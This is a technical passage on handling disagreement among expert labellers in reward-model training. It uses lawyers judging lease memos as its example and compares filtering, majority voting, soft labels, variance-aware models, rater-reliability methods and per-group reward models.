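In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of lease memos, 600 pairs have one clearly better memo, which both the lawyers and an automatic rubric score pick 95% of the time. In the other 400 pairs, one memo is firm and the other cautious. Half the lawyers always choose the firm memo, and the other half always choose the cautious one. The automatic score adds a point for every risk mentioned, so the cautious memo always scores higher.

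The table shows how often two new lawyers would agree about the surviving pairs:

| Rule for keeping a pair | Pairs kept | Share contested | Two new lawyers agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 40% | 74% | 0.49 |
| One lawyer must match the score | 743 | 27% | 80% | 0.59 |
| Two lawyers must match the score | 615 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |

Kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.68 only because more of the remaining pairs are clear-cut.

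Among the 600 clear pairs, requiring one lawyer to match the score cuts the share of wrong labels from 5% to about 0.3%. But every contested pair that survives the filter has a label favoring the cautious memo, so a reward model trained on the filtered data would learn from a unanimous preference for caution, even though the lawyers were evenly divided on those pairs.

Neither paper on the legal datasets reports agreement before and after filtering, so the size of the effect in real data is unknown. But Huang and colleagues had people recheck a 5% sample. With ties included, the recheckers agreed with each other 79.2% of the time and with the automatic labels 79.9% of the time. If the sample came from the final dataset, as seems likely, the original annotators had matched the automatic label on every pair in it. The recheckers still disagreed with that label about one time in five, so the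 perfect agreement in the filtered data came partly from the filter.

Written criteria don't prevent such conflicts. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for reward models that covers text, images, audio and video. Three annotators judged each pair under a specific written criterion. The researchers discarded 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted.

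Leung and colleagues used six LLM judges to propose the original labels. The judges disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions, and a person settled each one. The study kept these contested decisions, and all eight LLM judges in the main test did worse on the ones about relevance. The best judge's F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected citations, was 0.91 overall but 0.83 on those cases. The weakest judge's fell from 0.70 to 0.42. Dropping the contested cases would have made every judge look better at assessing relevance. The results for factual support were mixed, and three judges scored higher on the contested cases, so disagreement among LLM judges doesn't always identify the decisions that other models are less accurate on.

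A developer who filters pairs can check what the filter removes by asking several new lawyers to label a sample of the rejected pairs. If the same lawyers keep choosing the firm memo, the filter has removed one side of a professional disagreement, not just mistakes.

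## Can a reward model learn from disagreement instead of voting it away?

Majority voting can erase one side of a professional disagreement, as filtering can, but it works well against random error. The table compares independent mistakes at a flip rate of 0.2 with a pair on which 60% of lawyers always want the firm memo and 40% always want the cautious one:

| Lawyers voting | Random error: majority picks the better memo | Two standards: majority picks the firm memo |
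|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 94% | 68% |
| 11 | 99% | 75% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 85% |

Extra votes bring the labels closer to the right answer when disagreement is random, but when lawyers hold two different standards, they make the labels look nearly unanimous on a question that still divides the profession. If the same three people vote on every pair, the minority view can disappear from the labels completely. The strict Thai bar examiner, for example, would have been outvoted two to one on all three contested answers.

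Voting also works badly when raters differ a lot in skill. If one lawyer is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are guessing, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the colleagues.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined majority labels for hateful and offensive posts. The results suggest that training on these labels makes a model overconfident about the posts that divided the annotators. The paper proposes that reward models have the same problem but doesn't test this. It also acknowledges that a two-to-one split may only mean that one annotator misread the post.

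### More votes per pair, or more pairs?

Each extra vote on a pair uses up a label that could have gone to a new pair. The last column below estimates what 30,000 labels are worth at a flip rate of 0.2, using the earlier rule that the value of a label shrinks by (1 − 2e)²:

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Wrong labels after voting | Equivalent number of error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 20% | 10,800 |
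| 3 | 10,000 | 10% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 6% | 4,700 |

By this rule, labeling each pair once is more efficient at any flip rate, because a majority vote of three uses three labels but is worth at most 2.25 single ones. The comparison assumes that new pairs are free, which is nearly true when a language model writes the memos and the lawyer's time is the main expense.

Liu and colleagues estimate that each human label for Skywork-Reward-V2 cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes. At those prices, 30,000 labels would cost at most $21,000. At the median pace in JudgmentBench, where many of the lawyers were probably skimming, the same number would cost about $120,000 if lawyers were paid $125 an hour and $960,000 if they were paid $1,000 an hour.

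Developers still need repeated votes to make test labels as accurate as possible, because errors in those labels limit the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. They also need repeated votes to see where experts disagree, which single labels can't show. A developer collecting 30,000 labels could get single labels for 27,000 pairs and use the other 3,000 labels to have five lawyers judge each of 600 pairs.

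### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the share of raters who chose each memo. If q is the share who chose memo A, the loss becomes:

loss = −[q · log σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A)]

When three of five lawyers choose A, q is 0.6 and the loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.41. A majority label would instead push the reward model's predicted probability of A toward 1.

If every pair has the same number of votes, training on soft labels gives the same best-fitting scores as training on each vote separately. Meta's experiment with three annotators per pair was therefore effectively a test of soft labels. Keeping all three votes gave no consistent advantage over keeping one at random.

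*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares soft labels with majority labels on datasets of chatbot replies with split votes. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on two of the datasets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual choice, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

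| Training data and benchmark | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four comparisons. In the second row, the reward model trained on majority labels was so overconfident that always predicting 50% would have given a better Brier score. When Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small language model, its answers soon got worse with majority labels but not with soft ones. Another reward model graded those answers, so the result doesn't show that people would have noticed the decline.

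Soft labels don't remove random error. At a flip rate of 0.2, three lawyers will split on 48% of the pairs that have one clearly better memo, so many clear cases will look contested. The vote share also doesn't record which lawyers chose which memo. Even if the reward model learns the right gap for a 60:40 split, a weak penalty in the next stage can turn that gap into a near-certain preference for the firm memo.

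### Predicting a spread as well as a score

The Bradley-Terry model has only one way to represent disagreement, which is to move two scores closer together. It can't distinguish two mediocre memos from two memos that some lawyers love and others reject. A variance-aware reward model gives each memo an average score, r, and a spread, s, which measures how much raters differ about it:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

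Φ turns the result into a probability, much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model. With a score gap of 1 and a combined spread of 4, about 60% of lawyers would choose A. A gap of 10 and a combined spread of 40 give the same 60%, so preference labels alone can't determine the scale of the scores and spreads.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer passes a low bar for quality, and the other whether it passes a high bar. Say a developer asks lawyers whether each memo is acceptable and whether it is excellent, and sets the two bars at −1 and 1:

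| Memo | Call it acceptable | Call it excellent | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

The calculation first converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations, z, which is 1 for 84%, 2 for 98% and 0 for 50%. The spread is the distance between the bars divided by the difference between the two z values, which is 2 / (1 − 0) = 2 for memo A. The average score is the low bar plus the spread times the first z value, which is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 for memo A. The memos have the same average score, but lawyers disagree more about A.

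After training on MultiPref, the 3-billion-parameter model with anchors reached 78% to 82% on RewardBench. A version that predicted spreads without anchors reached 73%, about the same as with soft labels alone. But one anchored version scored 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the 59.3% for soft labels.

The anchors in these tests came from an existing reward model or from LLM judges, so they also added outside judgments of quality. The comparison didn't include a standard reward model trained with the same extra labels, so some of the gain may come from those judgments rather than from predicting the spread.

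Fang and colleagues also found that selecting answers by the average score minus a multiple of the spread gave better answers. In legal work, this rule would favor memo B. It would protect clients from advice that many lawyers think is wrong, but it would also penalize bold advice that a competent minority strongly supports. Both kinds of advice widen the spread, as do random mistakes, so the spread can't distinguish them.

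### Estimating which labels are wrong

Another approach assumes that each pair has a true preference and that some labels have flipped it. If p is the chance that a lawyer who never slips would choose A, and ε is the chance of a flip, then:

P(label says A) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Christiano and colleagues used an early version of this correction to allow for random answers, with ε fixed at 5%. The correction can undo the shrinking of score gaps. If 77% of labels favor A and ε is 20%, the best-fitting p is 95%, which restores the gap of 2.94 from the earlier example. But if the 23% who chose B really preferred it, the model wrongly learns a 95:5 split instead of 77:23.

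Newer methods estimate the flip probability during training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, the current name for Robust Preference Optimization, estimate a reliability for each rater, which is the chance that her label is correct. Take a lawyer with a reliability of 0.8 who chooses memo B when the model being trained puts the chance that B is better at only 10%. The probability that her label is correct is:

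(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Training then gives B 31% of the weight and A 69%. The method next resets her reliability to the average of these probabilities over all her labels, then repeats both steps.

The method improved four ways of training a language model directly on preference pairs. The best-known result is for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, whose length-adjusted win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. That gain depended on starting the reliability estimate at 0.9. An earlier version of the study reports win rates of about 31% with three other starting values, a gain of 2 to 3 points.

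The labels in that test came from reward models and had no rater names, so Cao and colleagues treated them all as coming from one rater. In separate tests with artificial errors, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. The current version of the paper also reports gains on MultiPref's human labels.

Reliability estimates are harder to trust when experts have two standards. Suppose 70% of lawyers want firm memos, 30% want cautious ones, and the two groups agree on only 36% of pairs. As the model learns the majority's standard, its estimate of a cautious lawyer's reliability could settle near 0.36. Because that is below 0.5, her choice of a memo would then count as evidence against that memo.

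In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that each pair's label has been flipped. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and the gap in their scores. A pair has no effect on training if the estimate is 0.5, and training can reverse its label if the estimate is higher.

In a test with 40% of the training labels artificially flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO judged 79% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO. FA-DPO's accuracy was also 79% with 20% of labels flipped. This is surprising, because randomly flipping 40% should leave far less to learn from.

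The likely explanation is that the flips were far from random. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a formula based on features of the answers, and average length closely tracked the estimated flip probability, so FA-DPO could learn which labels to reverse. Lawyers may well make more mistakes on long memos, but they won't get every memo above a certain length wrong. They may also disagree more about long memos for good reasons, and FA-DPO would treat those disagreements as flips.

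### Estimating which raters to trust

Developers who know who gave each label can look for raters whose labels carry little information. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers instead of preferences. Each rater gets an expertise value, β, between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the penalty β in RLHF. The method treats her label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among K possible answers:

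P(label) = β × (model's prediction) + (1 − β) / K

A rater's labels count fully in training when her β is near 1 and hardly at all when it is near 0. The method learns each β along with the model and needs no answer key.

The strongest evidence for REALM comes from three text-classification datasets with real crowd labels. The researchers built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so the raters differed more than an ordinary panel would. The table shows accuracy for a 250-million-parameter model:

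| Task | One label per item: ordinary training | One label per item: REALM | All labels: ordinary training | All labels: majority vote | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this comment a personal attack? | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 93.5% |
| Is it toxic, neutral or healthy? | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Is this film review positive? | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 89.3% |

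On two of the tasks, majority voting did worse than training on every label. REALM helped even when each item had only one label, which makes voting impossible. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. It might not help with labels from a panel of similarly careful lawyers either.

Preference labels would be a difficult case for REALM because they have only two possible answers. In one test, it assigned an expertise value of only 0.28 to a simulated rater who answered two-way questions correctly 90% of the time. The comment and film-review tasks show that REALM can still improve accuracy on such questions, but Ghiasvand and colleagues advise against reading the expertise values as estimates of accuracy. REALM also gives each rater a single value for a whole task. A version with separate values for different tasks did well in simulations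 and could suit raters whose expertise varies, such as a property lawyer who knows little about insolvency.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how often each rater mistakes one preference for another, infer the most likely true label, and give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. They report better results than standard training. Under their formula, an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

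All these reliability estimates depend on agreement with other raters or with a model trained on their labels, so a careless lawyer and a careful lawyer with an unusual standard can both score low.

### What the tests cover

| Method | Random error | Systematic disagreement | Labels used in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Reduces it if errors are independent | Erases the smaller side | Real crowd labels and simulated ones |
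| Soft labels | Leaves it in | Keeps the vote share, but not who is on each side | Split votes on chatbot replies |
| Variance-aware reward model | Mixes it into the spread | Records how much raters differ, but not who is on each side | Split votes on chatbot replies, with anchors from models |
| RE-PO | Corrects for it | Treats the smaller side as mistaken | Labels from models, artificial flips and real split votes |
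| FA-DPO | Corrects for it if errors follow measurable features | Treats it as error | Artificial flips, plus existing datasets without added flips |
| REALM | Reduces the influence of unreliable raters | Treats unusual raters as guessing | Real crowd labels and simulated ones, for classification only |

None of these tests used practicing professionals' judgments of long documents in their own field. REALM's tests included biomedical questions, but the raters were simulated.

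### Separate reward models for separate groups

If a developer knows which group each expert belongs to, it can train a separate reward model for each group or a single model that takes the group's name as an input. In the earlier panel, one group added 2 points for firmness and the other subtracted 2, so the pooled reward model gave firmness no weight. Separate models could each learn their own group's value, but each would have only half the labels. A single model could use both groups' labels to learn about the qualities they both like. Either way, random error within each group would remain.

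The groups also have to match how the experts actually disagree. The trial and appellate judges in the earlier example split exactly by role, but two litigators may disagree for reasons unrelated to their job. A developer can check by training more reward models on randomly formed groups. If these predict their members' choices as well as the models trained on groups formed by job title, job titles don't explain the disagreement.

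The developer then has to decide which scores will train the language model. Here are three drafts, scored by reward models for a firm group with 60% of the lawyers and a cautious group with 40%:

| Draft | Firm group's score | Cautious group's score | Weighted average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| Cautious | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The weighted average favors the firm draft. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) discusses alternatives designed for diverse groups, including MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to raise the score of the worst-off group. On these numbers, MaxMin-RLHF favors the mixed draft.

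However, Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 3 points to all the cautious group's scores wouldn't change any prediction about which drafts that group prefers, but it would raise the firm draft's lower score to 7, and the rule would then favor the firm draft over the mixed one. The developer has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale, because preference labels can't determine it.

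*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which is useful for deciding who should set the standard. Raters may apply the designers' standard, provide evidence about a fact, or have authority as representatives of the public. Whether a statute is still in force is a question of fact, so the developer should look for the right answer. How cautious a law firm's memos should be may be for the firm to decide. But a developer can't tell lawyers to apply the developer's standard and then claim that their labels represent the profession.

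*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, and proposes that models learn each user's preferences instead. A tenant could then choose between firm and cautious advice. This makes sense for tone and appetite for risk, but her preferences don't determine whether her lease's break clause is valid, and she may not know enough to judge how much risk she is taking.

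Some disagreements don't require choosing one group's standard over another's. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models of how different demographic groups label unsafe content. Majority voting loses some groups' reasons for calling content unsafe, and the paper suggests adding those reasons to the majority's model. A legal developer could similarly reject any memo with a fault that either litigators or in-house lawyers consider serious. But this works only for faults, and it can't settle a case where one group wants more caution and the other wants less. A long list of faults would also push the language model toward caution.

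### Letting experts confer

In adjudication, experts who disagree discuss the pair, or a senior colleague decides. This helps most when one expert has noticed something the others missed. In the earlier example, each lawyer had a 30% chance of finding the overruled case in memo A, so a majority of three chose the right memo only 22% of the time. If the three confer and anyone who found the case can show it to the others, they should choose correctly 66% of the time.

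Sending only disputed pairs to a senior lawyer also saves labels. If two lawyers each have a flip rate of 0.2, they disagree on 32% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.32 labels on average. If the senior lawyer is wrong 5% of the time, the final labels are right 94% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five lawyers with the same 0.2 flip rate. About 70% of the remaining errors come from pairs the senior lawyer never sees because the first two lawyers made the same mistake.

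None of this removes systematic disagreement. If a senior lawyer who likes firm memos settles every dispute between firmness and caution, all the disputed labels will favor firmness. The dataset will look more consistent than it would after a vote, but it will depend on one person's standard. Discussion can have a similar effect if junior lawyers defer to a senior colleague without being persuaded.

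Developers can limit the damage by recording each expert's first choice, her reason for it, and the reason for any later change. If a lawyer changed her choice because a colleague pointed out that a statute had been repealed, her first label was an error and the developer should correct it. If the lawyers disagreed because they pictured different clients, the developer should add detail to the request. If they agree on the facts and the client but still prefer different memos, the developer can keep the split as a soft label or train separate reward models. The developer should calculate kappa from the first choices, because the experts' labels are no longer independent after a discussion.

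Adjudication can also settle a class of cases at once. For example, the Thai examiners could have agreed on a score for the contested answers, and the Bar Council could have made that score the rule. Future examiners would then agree more often, but the Council would still have had to choose between the strict and lenient readings.
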